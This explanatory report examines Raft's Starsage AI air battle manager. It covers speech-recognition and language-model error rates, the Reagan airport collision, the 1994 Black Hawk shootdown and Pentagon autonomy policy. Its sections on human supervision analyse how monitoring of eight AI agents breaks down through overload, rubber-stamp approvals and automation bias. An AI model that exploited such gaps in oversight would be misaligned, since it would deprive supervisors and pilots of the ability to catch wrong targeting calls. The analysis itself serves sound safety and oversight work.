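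Suppose Hatchet 1 and Hatchet 2 have separate agents on separate channels, and both pilots have heard of two groups, north and south. A third group then appears farther south. Hatchet 1's agent announces a new picture with three groups: north, middle and south. Hatchet 2's agent has not yet done so. When Hatchet 1 tells the flight "targeted south group", meaning the new group, Hatchet 2 thinks Hatchet 1 has taken the old south group, which is now the middle one. Hatchet 2 goes north and nobody attacks the middle group, even though each agent may have described the enemy correctly to its own pilot.

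On a shared frequency, the two pilots would have heard the names change at the same time, and a controller listening to both could also have caught and corrected the mistake. Once a fighter has properly claimed a group as "targeted", the controller no longer has to keep announcing it as untargeted or warning that fighter about it. If eight agents share the controller's work, all of them need to know about the claim immediately.

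Pilots check the controller in the same way. If Anvil calls five contacts and Hatchet 3's radar shows six, Hatchet 3 can say so and the whole force hears it. Controllers count "contacts" while fighters report "strength", so listeners can tell whose sensor a number came from. If a pilot corrects a private agent, the other pilots hear the correction only if the system passes it on.

Human controllers face a small version of this problem when they divide the sky into lanes, each with its own controller. ALSSA warns that a group flying along or across a boundary requires more communication between the controllers, because both may send fighters after it, or each may leave it to the other. With a separate channel for every pilot, any group that two pilots can reach would need the same coordination. Computers can exchange information much faster than people can by talking, but they still have to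 identify each group the same way.

There appears to be no published study of how much pilots lose when they stop hearing each other's calls. Link 16 would make up for some of this loss by showing them all the same tracks, and a flight would normally still have its own radio channel. A workable compromise would keep picture calls, new names and targeting claims on the shared frequency and use private channels for BRAA answers that matter to only one pilot. The agents would also need one common list of groups and names, so that no pilot heard a new name before the others did.

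## How software turns radio speech and radar tracks into a spoken call

To answer a pilot who asks for the picture, a program has to turn the pilot's speech into text, work out who is asking and what they want, find the answer in its radar tracks and speak it over the radio. A fault at any stage can leave the pilot with no answer or, worse, a fluent call with an incorrect number.

Raft has published few details of Starsage's design. The best-documented program that does similar work is SkyEye, a free, open-source controller for players of the flight simulator Digital Combat Simulator. The best evidence on error rates comes from civil air traffic control, where pilots and controllers also use short set phrases on noisy radios.

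### What Raft has disclosed

The known parts of Starsage are those Raft reported from Capstone 5: voice input and output, a Link 16 reader and a connection to the communications server of a Tactical Operations Center-Light kit. Raft's release on the exercise describes the company's technology as "limited-language, voice-activated AI". The phrase suggests software that handles a restricted set of words and requests, but it comes from a standard paragraph about the company, and Raft does not define it.

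According to Raft's product page, *Automated, Voice-Assisted Battle Management*, Starsage uses speech recognition, "visual perception", decision-making and language translation for tasks that range from managing tankers to recommending targets. The page does not name any model or describe how Starsage does any of this. In an announcement about Capstone 24B, an earlier exercise at Nellis, Raft (2025) reported that its data platform had merged several sources into one dashboard and that the company had also delivered a prototype of Starsage. The platform ran in a lab with no connection to outside networks. If the prototype ran there too, it could not have used a commercial AI model over the internet.

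Raft has not disclosed which model transcribes the speech, whether fixed rules or a language model interprets the requests, or how Starsage merges radar tracks and composes its replies. It also has not said what hardware the system needs, what recordings were used to train it, or what it does when a transmission is unclear. Raft calls Starsage "agentic", which usually implies a language model, but a program using only fixed rules could have produced both calls that Fox News reported.

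### Receiving and transcribing the audio

The program's response depends on the sound that reaches it. With a fault like the one in the filter at Capstone 5, the pilot hears nothing, just as if the software had failed to understand.

SkyEye avoids this problem. Its developer, who posts as intruder11 (2025), explained that the program takes voice data straight from the network, without the static that players hear. SkyEye's popularity with players therefore does not show that it would work on a real radio. Raft did try live radios, but it published no error rates.

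The usual measure of a speech recognizer is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) attributes the high rates in aviation to fast speech, special vocabulary and noise on AM radio.

Developers often start with a general model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, and train it further on aviation recordings. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for controllers, cites results for one family of models tuned this way. *ATCCaps* (2026) tested another tuned version of Whisper on two sets of recordings. Park and Yang's *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) used 963 transmissions from the airport tower at Daytona Beach, Florida, setting aside 145 for testing.

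| Test recordings | Training of the Whisper model | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated air traffic control | Tuned on aviation speech | 1.19% | *ASTRA* |
| Real radio, several airports | Tuned on aviation speech | 16.74% | *ASTRA* |
| Real radio, ATCCaps set | Tuned on aviation speech | 14.85% | *ATCCaps* |
| Real radio, UWB-ATCC set | Same model as the row above | 20.02% | *ATCCaps* |
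| Daytona Beach tower | None beyond the general model | 66.84% | Park and Yang |
| Daytona Beach tower | 673 local transmissions | 26.09% | Park and Yang |
| Daytona Beach tower | The same 673 plus 288 synthetic ones | 21.88% | Park and Yang |

The gap between simulated and real radio matters most for Starsage because the August pilots may have spoken over a simulator's clean voice network. A low error rate on that network would be weak evidence of how accurately the software could transcribe speech from a real fighter's radio. None of the recordings in the table comes from air combat, where oxygen masks and hard turns would probably raise error rates and the smaller vocabulary might lower them.

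Improving a transcript's overall accuracy does not always make its callsigns more accurate. When Park and Yang added the synthetic speech, the word error rate fell, but the number of transmissions with a fully correct callsign went from 79 to 76 out of 133. Although that drop could be chance, the software still got at least part of the callsign wrong in more than two-fifths of the transmissions. *ATCCaps* likewise found that the remaining errors often involved long callsigns and place names.

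Heavy noise can also make a speech model invent words. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) warns that models not adapted to such noise may hallucinate or perform drastically worse. A missing word may leave a gap that the program can detect and ask about, but a request with an invented word can look normal.

Developers must also decide where to run the model. A small model on a computer at the command post keeps working when the enemy cuts the outside link, and the audio stays on the local network. A large model in a distant data center can use far more computing power. SkyEye supports both arrangements. According to SkyEye's original project page, an early version took a few seconds to recognize speech on a desktop processor. By 2025 intruder11 was recommending OpenAI's remote service to anyone without a recent Apple computer, and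 advised running the model on an ordinary processor only as a last resort. A slow recognizer may create extra work, since a pilot who hears nothing for several seconds is likely to ask again.

### Working out who is asking for what

SkyEye's *Player Guide* tells players to give the controller's callsign, their own callsign, a keyword and then any numbers. From "Anvil, Hatchet 1, spiked zero-five-zero", the program would extract a callsign, a request type and a bearing. "Spiked" means that the pilot's warning receiver shows an enemy radar. In response, SkyEye searches a 30-degree cone around that bearing and reports the nearest aircraft that could be responsible, which the guide calls a best-effort guess.

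Since transcripts contain errors, SkyEye looks for the closest match among known callsigns. The guide tells players to choose a word of two or three syllables followed by digits, because each digit helps error correction as much as two or three extra letters. It also advises against names such as "Knight", which sounds like "nine". Military callsigns mostly fit this pattern, but members of one flight share a word and differ only by a digit. If the program wrongly matched Hatchet 1 to a jet directly over the bullseye, it would answer "zero-nine-zero forty" instead of "zero-five-three fifty". The pilot could notice the error mainly because the reply would begin with the other jet's callsign.

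Context can correct some of these errors. *V2TATC* (2026) matched spoken callsigns to surveillance tracks and searched across consecutive lines of the transcript, because a callsign can be split between two transmissions. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested software on 250 radio calls from an airport without a control tower. Given background information about the setting, the software identified speakers and their intentions with high accuracy even though many words were transcribed incorrectly. A military system could similarly use the Air Tasking Order as a list of expected callsigns, though this would work less well for an aircraft that joined the mission late.

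Software can interpret the transcribed request with either a fixed grammar or a language model. SkyEye uses Whisper for transcription, but its developer deliberately kept language models out of every later step. He argues that air combat communication has a small vocabulary, and that a few hundred lines of ordinary code can interpret it and work out the answer in milliseconds. A language model, he says, would be slower, less consistent and harder to test. The drawback of SkyEye's approach is that players must follow strict rules. They must say "nine" rather than the "niner" of aviation radio, and the program ignores anyone who forgets to address it first, which the guide calls a surprisingly common mistake.

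A language model can handle a pilot who departs from the format, for example by explaining at check-in that one jet has a failed radar and another is ten minutes late. In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) used models that take in speech directly to extract callsigns, commands and values, and to check whether pilots had repeated their instructions correctly. The evidence for the check on repeated instructions comes from case studies, which show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

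*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) reports poor results from a larger test. Eleven language models received accurate written transcripts of 1,000 ground-control transmissions from Changi Airport in Singapore and had to identify the type of action and every critical detail. The best model, GPT-5.1, got everything right in 42% of cases. The leading models often identified more than 94% of callsigns correctly, but several models found fewer than a fifth of the runway names.

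Chang and colleagues then tested a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, on transcripts produced by speech recognition software. With the large version of Whisper, its fully correct answers fell from 16% to approximately zero. This is close to a worst case, since they had tuned neither model for the task and the language model saw each transmission without the ones before it. Newer or specially trained models would probably do better.

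Speed is another obstacle. The models in the Changi test took an average of 3.4 to 20 seconds to process each transmission, and GPT-5.1 took four seconds. A system would need a faster model, a simpler task or no language model at this stage to match the two-second response credited to Starsage.

### Merging tracks and grouping contacts

Next, the program needs an accurate air picture. Radar and Link 16 may both report the same aircraft at different times and in slightly different places, so the software has to determine whether the reports describe one aircraft or two.

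Suppose Anvil's radar shows an enemy at bullseye 090 degrees, 40 miles, flying west at 480 knots. A Link 16 report puts an enemy at 090 degrees, 41.3 miles, but the report is ten seconds old. The aircraft flies 1.3 miles in ten seconds, so the two positions match once the software corrects for the delay. Without that correction, the software might count the aircraft twice and report a group of five as six.

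Programs usually adjust two reports to a common time and merge them if the remaining difference is smaller than the expected sensor error. If the limit for merging is too loose, the program counts two enemies flying close together as one, and if it is too strict, the program counts one enemy twice. A wrong merge can also attach a friendly aircraft's identity to an enemy track, or the reverse. A pilot may notice a wrong count on the jet's own radar, but a wrong identity is harder to catch and much more dangerous.

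SkyEye has an easier task because it reads positions from the simulator and does not check whether mountains would hide an aircraft from radar. It can still miss threats because, according to the player guide, the simulator sometimes marks an aircraft as destroyed while it can still fly and shoot, which removes it from SkyEye's data. A player's own aircraft can also disappear from the data, and then SkyEye can process the player's request but cannot locate the player. Starsage's simulated feed in August could have had similar faults, although nobody has reported any.

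Once the tracks are right, grouping is mostly geometry, and software can apply ALSSA's three-mile rule exactly. But if the distance between two contacts drifts between 2.9 and 3.1 miles, a program may announce one group, then two, then one again. A programmer can prevent this by making the software wait for a wider gap before it splits a group, though some calls will then break the written rule.

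The three-mile rule for grouping contacts is also ambiguous. If five aircraft fly in a line, two miles apart, each is within three miles of its neighbor, but the first and last are eight miles apart. A program that keeps adding nearby contacts would call one group, while a program that requires every pair to be within three miles would call more than one. A human controller may use judgment in such cases, but a programmer has to decide in advance how the software will handle them.

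SkyEye's release notes describe some ordinary bugs at this stage. In one early version, the program could respond to a player's request to identify a radar contact by describing the player's own aircraft, a fault that intruder11 (2024) reported fixing in September 2024. Until November 2025, some calls gave positions measured from the other side's bullseye, which would have sent the pilot to the wrong part of the sky even though the format and arithmetic were correct. One advantage of fixed rules is that the program repeats the same mistake when given the same inputs, so the developer can find the cause.

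Deciding which groups of aircraft to mention is harder than measuring them. SkyEye ranks the threats and describes the top three, but according to its guide, the ranking may leave out a highly dangerous enemy. A pilot who hears a short, clear picture can't tell that a threat has been left out.

### Choosing the words

The simplest way to compose a call is to use a template with blanks for the number of groups, position, altitude, direction and identity. The program fills each blank from its tracks, so it cannot produce a position that isn't in them, but it will repeat one that is wrong. Templates suit picture calls because the format is fixed, but they are much less useful when a pilot asks why the controller has changed the plan.

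A language model can answer such questions in free text, but it may make up facts. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues had nine models play the controller for a small plane on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The pilot's side came from a recording with 36 exchanges. The researchers varied the instructions and the conversation history, and generated 19,440 replies.

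The models were better at sounding like controllers than at giving the right instruction. Another language model scored a selection of the replies from 1 to 5, and the averages were about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for correctness. A human expert who rescored 180 replies rated correctness about a point higher but still ranked it lowest. The expert could see the first scores, which may have influenced the ratings. The scored replies were the ones that most resembled the real controller's, so the full set was probably worse.

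Two of the failures would matter in air combat. Under the most restrictive instructions, models answered "Roger" repeatedly and missed a point where the controller had to end radar service and hand the plane to another tower. Each "Roger" became part of the conversation history and made the next one more likely. Performance recovered when the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's. But the real replies contained wind and altimeter readings, and models given those replies began adding readings with invented values.

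Adding rules to the instructions did not help, and adding a complete example from another flight improved the style but did not significantly raise the scores. The models had no live data on traffic or weather, so they often lacked the information needed to answer correctly. Because Starsage had a sensor feed and the Air Tasking Order, the study is weak evidence about its accuracy. It does provide good evidence against relying on a model's own text for facts.

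A sensible compromise is to use a language model to interpret unusual requests and a template to give the answer. If an answer needs free text, a separate program could check every number and identity in the draft against the tracks before transmission. The word "hostile" needs particular care, since a language model might use it only because it is common in such calls.

Simply using a larger model would not solve the problem. Among the models that developers can download and run themselves, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) resembled the real controller about as closely as one with 32 billion. The largest of these models came last, partly because it kept generating explanations instead of the radio call. Typical response times ranged from 0.26 seconds for a small local model to 1.74 seconds for a large remote one. Both are fast enough for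 a picture call, not counting the time for speech recognition.

### Speaking, logging and passing on the update

A program can speak by joining recorded words together or by synthesizing new speech. The simulator's built-in controller uses recordings, which sound robotic but limit it to words that someone chose in advance. SkyEye synthesizes a natural-sounding voice. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that fluency is risky because listeners use it to decide how closely to check what they hear.

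A picture from SkyEye can occupy the frequency for 20 to 30 seconds. If the program fixes all its words before it starts to speak, the last position will be out of date when the pilot hears it. It could instead calculate each position just before speaking it. SkyEye saves time by addressing a whole flight at once rather than reading out each aircraft's callsign. It still has to find a gap in the conversation and needs some way to tell whether the pilot received the call.

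The log should hold timestamped records of the original audio, the transcript, the radar tracks at that moment and the words the program transmitted. Without the audio, an investigator could not tell whether a wrong answer came from a misheard pilot or a bad track.

A fixed message format suits digital updates like those Starsage reportedly prepared because it lets the receiving computers distinguish the aircraft count from the time. But an error in an update can spread to people who never heard the original exchange. If Starsage miscounted the aircraft at check-in and a pilot corrected it by voice, everyone who had received the update would still have the wrong number until the software sent a correction.

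### How small errors add up

Suppose a program transcribes the call, identifies the request, finds the right tracks and words the answer, and that it gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors at one step are independent of errors at the others, the chance that all four are right is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.922

About 92% of the answers would be right. Over 20 calls, the chance of no error would be about 20%. To make the whole chain 98% reliable, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

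Errors in different steps tend to occur in the same calls, because a burst of static can spoil both the callsign and the request. The overall success rate may therefore be better than the multiplication suggests. A program can also recover from an error by asking the pilot to "say again." But the calculation leaves out errors in the radio link, the synthesized voice and the digital update. The 99% success rate reported for Starsage in an earlier experiment is hard to interpret until Raft discloses which steps it covers.

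### Would Starsage have prevented the Reagan airport collision?

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Mishra told Fox News that the collision "never would have happened" if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had had Raft's technology. She added, "It's just data, and then execution on the data."

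The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found many more causes. The table lists the main ones from its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) and judges two hypothetical agents against each. One agent speaks on the controller's frequencies, and the other sends alerts by data link to cockpit equipment. The judgments about the agents are inferences from the NTSB's findings.

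| Cause or contributing factor | Could a voice agent have removed it? | Could a data-link agent have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, did not review it properly and did not act on warnings | No | No |
| Air traffic control relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other | No, but it could have told them where to look | No, but it could have shown them where to look |
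| The helicopter crew did not keep clear of the airliner by sight | Possibly, with a precise position or a turn | Possibly, with an alert the crew could see or hear |
| An overloaded tower team gave incomplete traffic information and no safety alerts | Possibly | Possibly |
| The Army had not taught its pilots about altimeter error, and the helicopter flew too high | No, but it might have warned the crew | No, but it might have warned the crew |
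| Neither aircraft's equipment gave an effective collision warning | Partly, by speaking a warning | Yes, with suitable cockpit equipment |
| The airport accepted more traffic than the tower could comfortably handle | No | No |
| The FAA and the Army managed safety poorly and did not share data well | No | No |

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that an airliner was circling to runway 33, but static cut out the word "circling". The instructor pilot reported seeing the airliner but was probably looking at another airplane, since several were lined up for a different runway. The controller never told the airliner's crew about the helicopter.

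Roughly 26 seconds before impact, the tower's conflict alert went off. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, so the crew did not receive the words "pass behind". The crew would have been no more likely to hear an AI's voice through the blocked transmission or the earlier static.

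A voice agent would have had better chances at other moments. It could have warned the airliner's crew two minutes before impact, while the controller was busy with other aircraft. When the conflict alert sounded, it could have told each crew where the other aircraft was and to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB concluded that such a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. Even after the blocked call, software that checked readbacks might have detected that the helicopter crew had not repeated "pass behind" and repeated the instruction, though by then little more than ten seconds would have been left.

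The tower's computers already had the data and had detected the conflict, but the difficulty was knowing which alerts mattered. The NTSB cited estimates that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are a nuisance, and it counted five activations in the 18 minutes before the accident. Speaking every alert would have crowded the frequency with false alarms, but an agent that filtered them might have left out this one. Raft has published nothing to show how Starsage would select which alerts to speak.

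Altitude warnings have the same weakness. Of 523 helicopter flights that the NTSB examined on that part of the route, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point, so an agent that warned every crew above the limit would have issued warnings on about half the flights.

A data-link agent would have avoided the blocked voice channel, but it would have needed a way to reach the pilots. The helicopter crew's tablets could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots told investigators that they did not usually watch the tablets on these low-level routes, and their helmets could not receive the sound. The airliner had no equipment to receive position broadcasts from other aircraft. Its older collision-avoidance system called out "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact without giving a direction, and it could not issue escape instructions at such a low altitude.

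The NTSB simulated two kinds of better equipment, neither of which needs a conversational AI agent. A system that used position broadcasts would have alerted the airliner's crew to the helicopter's position 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. In another simulation, the airliner had a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to issue maneuver instructions down to 300 feet, and the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

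Mishra's claim that the accident "never would have happened" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. An agent with access to the tower's radar, permission to give instructions and a good way to rank alerts might have prevented it, but no public evidence shows that Starsage has ever kept real aircraft apart.

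## How people supervise an AI controller and who answers for a wrong call

In the August 2025 test, pilots could ask for the human battle manager, but it is unclear whether the manager approved each of Starsage's calls or only listened to them. Mishra told Fox News that "if it's a life-or-death decision, humans should always be in the loop", and that she thought the technology was already capable. She did not say whether a picture call counts as a life-or-death decision. Such a call only gives a pilot information, but the pilot may fire because of it less than a minute later.

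### Three ways to supervise

Suppose Anvil is now a human battle manager who supervises eight AI agents, one for each fighter in Hatchet and Lancer flights. Anvil could approve every call, listen and interrupt, or wait until a pilot asks for help.

If Anvil must approve every call, the agent drafts each one and Anvil checks it against the radar display before releasing it. Pilots never hear a call that Anvil has rejected, but they also have to wait for the correct calls while the enemy keeps moving.

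If Anvil only listens, each agent speaks immediately, and Anvil can correct a mistake only after the pilot has heard it. For example, if an agent calls a friendly group "hostile" and Anvil needs five seconds to notice and break in, the pilot believes for those five seconds that the rules of engagement allow a shot.

If Anvil waits for requests, the pilots have to find the mistakes themselves. They have a reason to ask Anvil if their radar shows six aircraft when the agent reported five, but not if they hear a clear, plausible call about a group outside their radar coverage. When they do ask, Anvil has been busy with other work and has to study the tracks before giving a useful answer.

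| Design | Delay for the pilot | Anvil's workload | Errors Anvil can catch | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each call | Checking time plus any queue | Highest, and grows with every agent | Wrong positions, groupings and identities, and threats missing from the draft | Faults in the tracks that Anvil and the agent share |
| Listen and interrupt | None, but corrections come late | Constant listening | Errors that Anvil hears and recognizes | Calls on a channel Anvil is not following, and errors a pilot acts on at once |
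| Answer on request | None until a pilot asks, then the time Anvil needs to catch up | Lowest, with sudden peaks | Errors that a pilot suspects | Plausible errors, and threats the agent left out |

If the manager in the August test did not approve calls, the arrangement combined listening with requests. The two work well together because the manager and the pilot can look at different evidence. How well the manager's listening works depends on how many conversations one person has to follow.

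### Eight agents and one supervisor

If each of the eight agents speaks for 10 seconds a minute, together they produce 80 seconds of speech a minute, which is too much for one person to hear, even without pauses. Mishra's one-to-one design makes this problem worse because each additional pilot adds another voice.

With eight separate channels, the voices also overlap. If the agents speak at random times, two or more are talking at once about 40% of the time, and nobody is talking about 23% of the time. Anvil can therefore follow at most 46 of the 80 seconds of speech, or 58%, even with perfect switching between channels and no pauses to think. The pilots' questions add more speech to follow.

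Approval takes less time per call if Anvil reads the drafts on a screen, but a queue can form. Suppose each agent drafts one call a minute, again at random times. If "load" is the share of Anvil's time that checking takes up, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before Anvil starts on a draft:

wait = load × checking time ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

| Time to check one draft | Checking work per minute | Average wait in the queue | Total delay | Distance a 480-knot target covers |
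|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 40 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.3 nautical miles |
| 6 seconds | 48 seconds | 12 seconds | 18 seconds | 2.4 nautical miles |
| 7 seconds | 56 seconds | 49 seconds | 56 seconds | 7.5 nautical miles |
| 8 seconds | 64 seconds | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

If each draft takes two seconds longer, a tolerable delay grows to nearly a minute. A supervisor under that pressure would probably start approving drafts faster than anyone can check them, and the approvals would then provide very little oversight.

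Anvil could instead approve only the calls that can do the most damage. If the agent calls one new group a minute "hostile" and Anvil spends seven seconds on each of these calls, the average wait in the queue is under half a second. In the meantime, the agent could call the group "bandit", which does not clear anyone to fire. Anvil would have time to listen to other calls, though not all of them. Waits would grow when several groups appeared at once, because the "hostile" calls would arrive together.

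The draft shows Anvil exactly what the agent is about to say, but the text of the pilot's question comes from the speech recognizer. If the recognizer has confused Hatchet 1 with another jet, the draft will look correct to Anvil even though it answers the wrong question.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

A supervisor with enough time may still rely on the computer's answer instead of looking at the evidence. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have studied it in pilots and other trained operators since the 1990s. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, Anvil approves the word "hostile" because it is in the draft, although the radar display shows a friendly transponder reply. In an error of omission, Anvil overlooks a third group because the agent mentioned only two.

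No published experiment appears to have measured how often supervisors of an AI air battle manager make either mistake. The danger is greatest when the software is good, because a supervisor who has approved a hundred correct calls in a row has little reason to expect a wrong one. More errors could even reach the pilots with more accurate software, as an example with invented catch rates shows. Eight calls a minute make 480 an hour. If 98% are right, about ten an hour are wrong, and an alert supervisor who catches 90% of those lets one through. If 99% are right, about five an hour are wrong, but a supervisor who has grown used to good calls and catches only half of them lets two or three through.

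Training could reduce the problem if it showed supervisors how the software fails as well as how it works. An instructor could add wrong calls to a simulated mission so that supervisors practiced catching them and learned which ones they had missed. A supervisor who has seen the software merge two aircraft into one track knows to look for that error, which a successful demonstration would not teach.

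The software could also display its confidence by marking doubtful calls, but this remedy is less certain because most marks will be false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 10 calls in 1,000 are wrong, and the software marks 9 of those 10 along with 5% of the correct calls. Of the roughly 59 calls it marks, about 50 are correct, so 85% of the marks are a nuisance. That is about the same as the NTSB's figure for conflict alerts in airport towers. Anvil would see a mark roughly every two minutes and would soon learn that most of them were wrong.

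Independent checks probably help most, provided they don't rely on the same data as the agent. If the agent and Anvil's display use the same merged tracks, a friendly jet misidentified as an enemy will look hostile to the agent and on the display, and Anvil will approve the call even after checking carefully. A direct transponder query, the fighter's own radar or a position report from the misidentified jet could expose the error. All of these take time, and they can fail at the same time.

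### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling the fighters. Every controller and pilot involved was human, and several checks should have prevented the attack.

The F-15 pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area they had come to clear of enemy aircraft. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the Air Tasking Order gave no details of the helicopter flight, and the AWACS controller did not tell the pilots about it. The fighters' electronics then failed to identify the helicopters as friendly. According to Time's *So, Who's to Blame?*, the pilots made a hurried attempt at a visual check and then fired two missiles. They believed the helicopters were Hinds, Soviet-designed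 attack helicopters that Iraq flew. Time also reported that senior Army pilots found a coding fault only after they had been called to give expert evidence at a court-martial.

The controllers had a chance to intervene. The AWACS crew was assigned to control and monitor helicopters in the area, but according to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, they believed they weren't responsible for controlling Army Black Hawks or making sure other aircraft knew about them. When investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, one officer did not know, and Captain Jim Wang, the crew's senior director, answered, "No one is responsible." Another officer said he "did nothing" when the F-15 pilots reported seeing two Hinds.

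That silence mattered because pilots who report a sighting and hear no objection may assume that the controller's information matches theirs. The controllers may also have assumed that pilots close enough to see the helicopters had identified them correctly, so each side could have relied on the other to catch a mistake.

New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* also describes a failure by Air Force leaders, who had not properly included Army helicopter flights in the wider air operation. Even a controller who made no mistakes would have been working from incomplete plans.

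The Air Force first charged six officers, according to The Roanoke Times' *'Friendly Fire' Officer Acquitted* (1995), but only Wang stood trial. Prosecutors argued that he had failed as a supervisor to realize that the helicopters were Black Hawks, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, and he faced up to nine months in prison. Before the trial, Wang said he had acted according to his training and "with the tools I was provided", according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Captain Faces Court-Martial in Iraq Friendly-Fire Incident* (1994). His lawyer called him a scapegoat for a failure of the whole control system, The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* reported. The jury acquitted him on all three counts of dereliction of duty after five hours.

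The other penalties were administrative. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists one officer who received a letter of reprimand and nine who received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counseling. After relatives of the dead complained that the military was not holding its people accountable, both houses of Congress investigated, and the new Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, did his own review. In August 1995 Fogleman barred several of the officers, including the F-15 pilots, from flying duties for three years.

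The case gives reasons both for and against using software. A program that compared every reported enemy with the last known positions of friendly aircraft might have flagged the "Hinds" as possibly friendly within seconds, and its designers would have had to decide in advance whether it should cover helicopters. But a program given only the Air Tasking Order would have lacked the same information as the controllers, and everyone else could have relied on it to catch mistakes.

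### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to two kinds of weapon system:

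- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may use autonomy to track and identify potential targets, set priorities among selected ones or cue potential ones to the operator.

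The directive does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems", and it leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary. Starsage has no missiles, and if it is a separate communications and planning tool, the directive does not cover it. It could also count as part of the fighter's weapon system, because the pilot uses its calls to find and choose targets. In that case, the directive's definitions lead to the classifications below, which are inferences from the 2023 text because the Pentagon has published no ruling on Starsage.

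| Output | Likely status if Starsage is part of the weapon system |
|---|---|
| "Minimum forces met" | Not a targeting function |
| A picture call | Semi-autonomous, because it cues potential targets to the pilot |
| The label "hostile" | Semi-autonomous, because it identifies potential targets and the pilot still chooses |
| An instruction to target a particular group | Semi-autonomous only if the pilot keeps control of the choice |
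| A target assignment to an uncrewed jet that fires without asking anyone | Autonomous, because no operator selects the target |

"Hostile" is the hardest of these to classify. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", and gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example. A controller who calls five aircraft hostile has identified a specific group that the pilots may engage, but a pilot can still ignore that group or attack another. The better reading is that the controller identifies a potential target and the pilot selects it. That reading is harder to defend if the pilot cannot question the label.

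The classification determines which requirements apply. Most new autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems do not need this approval, but they still need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, a legal review, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The services must also certify that operators have learned what the system can do. If Starsage falls outside the directive, that document imposes none of these requirements on it.

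The August test would not have needed a fielding review in any case, because the directive defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments".

The directive defines failure broadly enough to cover the mistakes an AI controller is likely to make. The definition includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, software faults, jamming, decoys and degraded communications. If a pilot fired on a friendly jet after a wrong "hostile" call, the directive would class it as an unintended engagement, whichever of these led to the call.

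### Policy since June 2026

The 2023 directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised version appeared to be public by early December, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 text.

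The memorandum covers AI throughout the national security agencies, so it applies to a system like Starsage whether or not that system counts as part of a weapon. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. A supervisor who can hear at most 58% of what eight agents say is arguably not monitoring them, but the memorandum doesn't set a minimum share that must be monitored or a time limit for corrections.

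Under another clause, no company may be able to make material changes to an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An update that changed how Starsage groups aircraft or when it calls them "hostile" would presumably count as material, since pilots and supervisors would have learned to work with the old behavior.

The memorandum also holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable, in a passage about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. That passage does not settle who answers for a friendly-fire death after a wrong radio call.

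A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego raised that kind of case in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He was treating advice from software as a possible cause of death in its own right, whereas the 2023 directive deals with such advice only as part of a weapon system.

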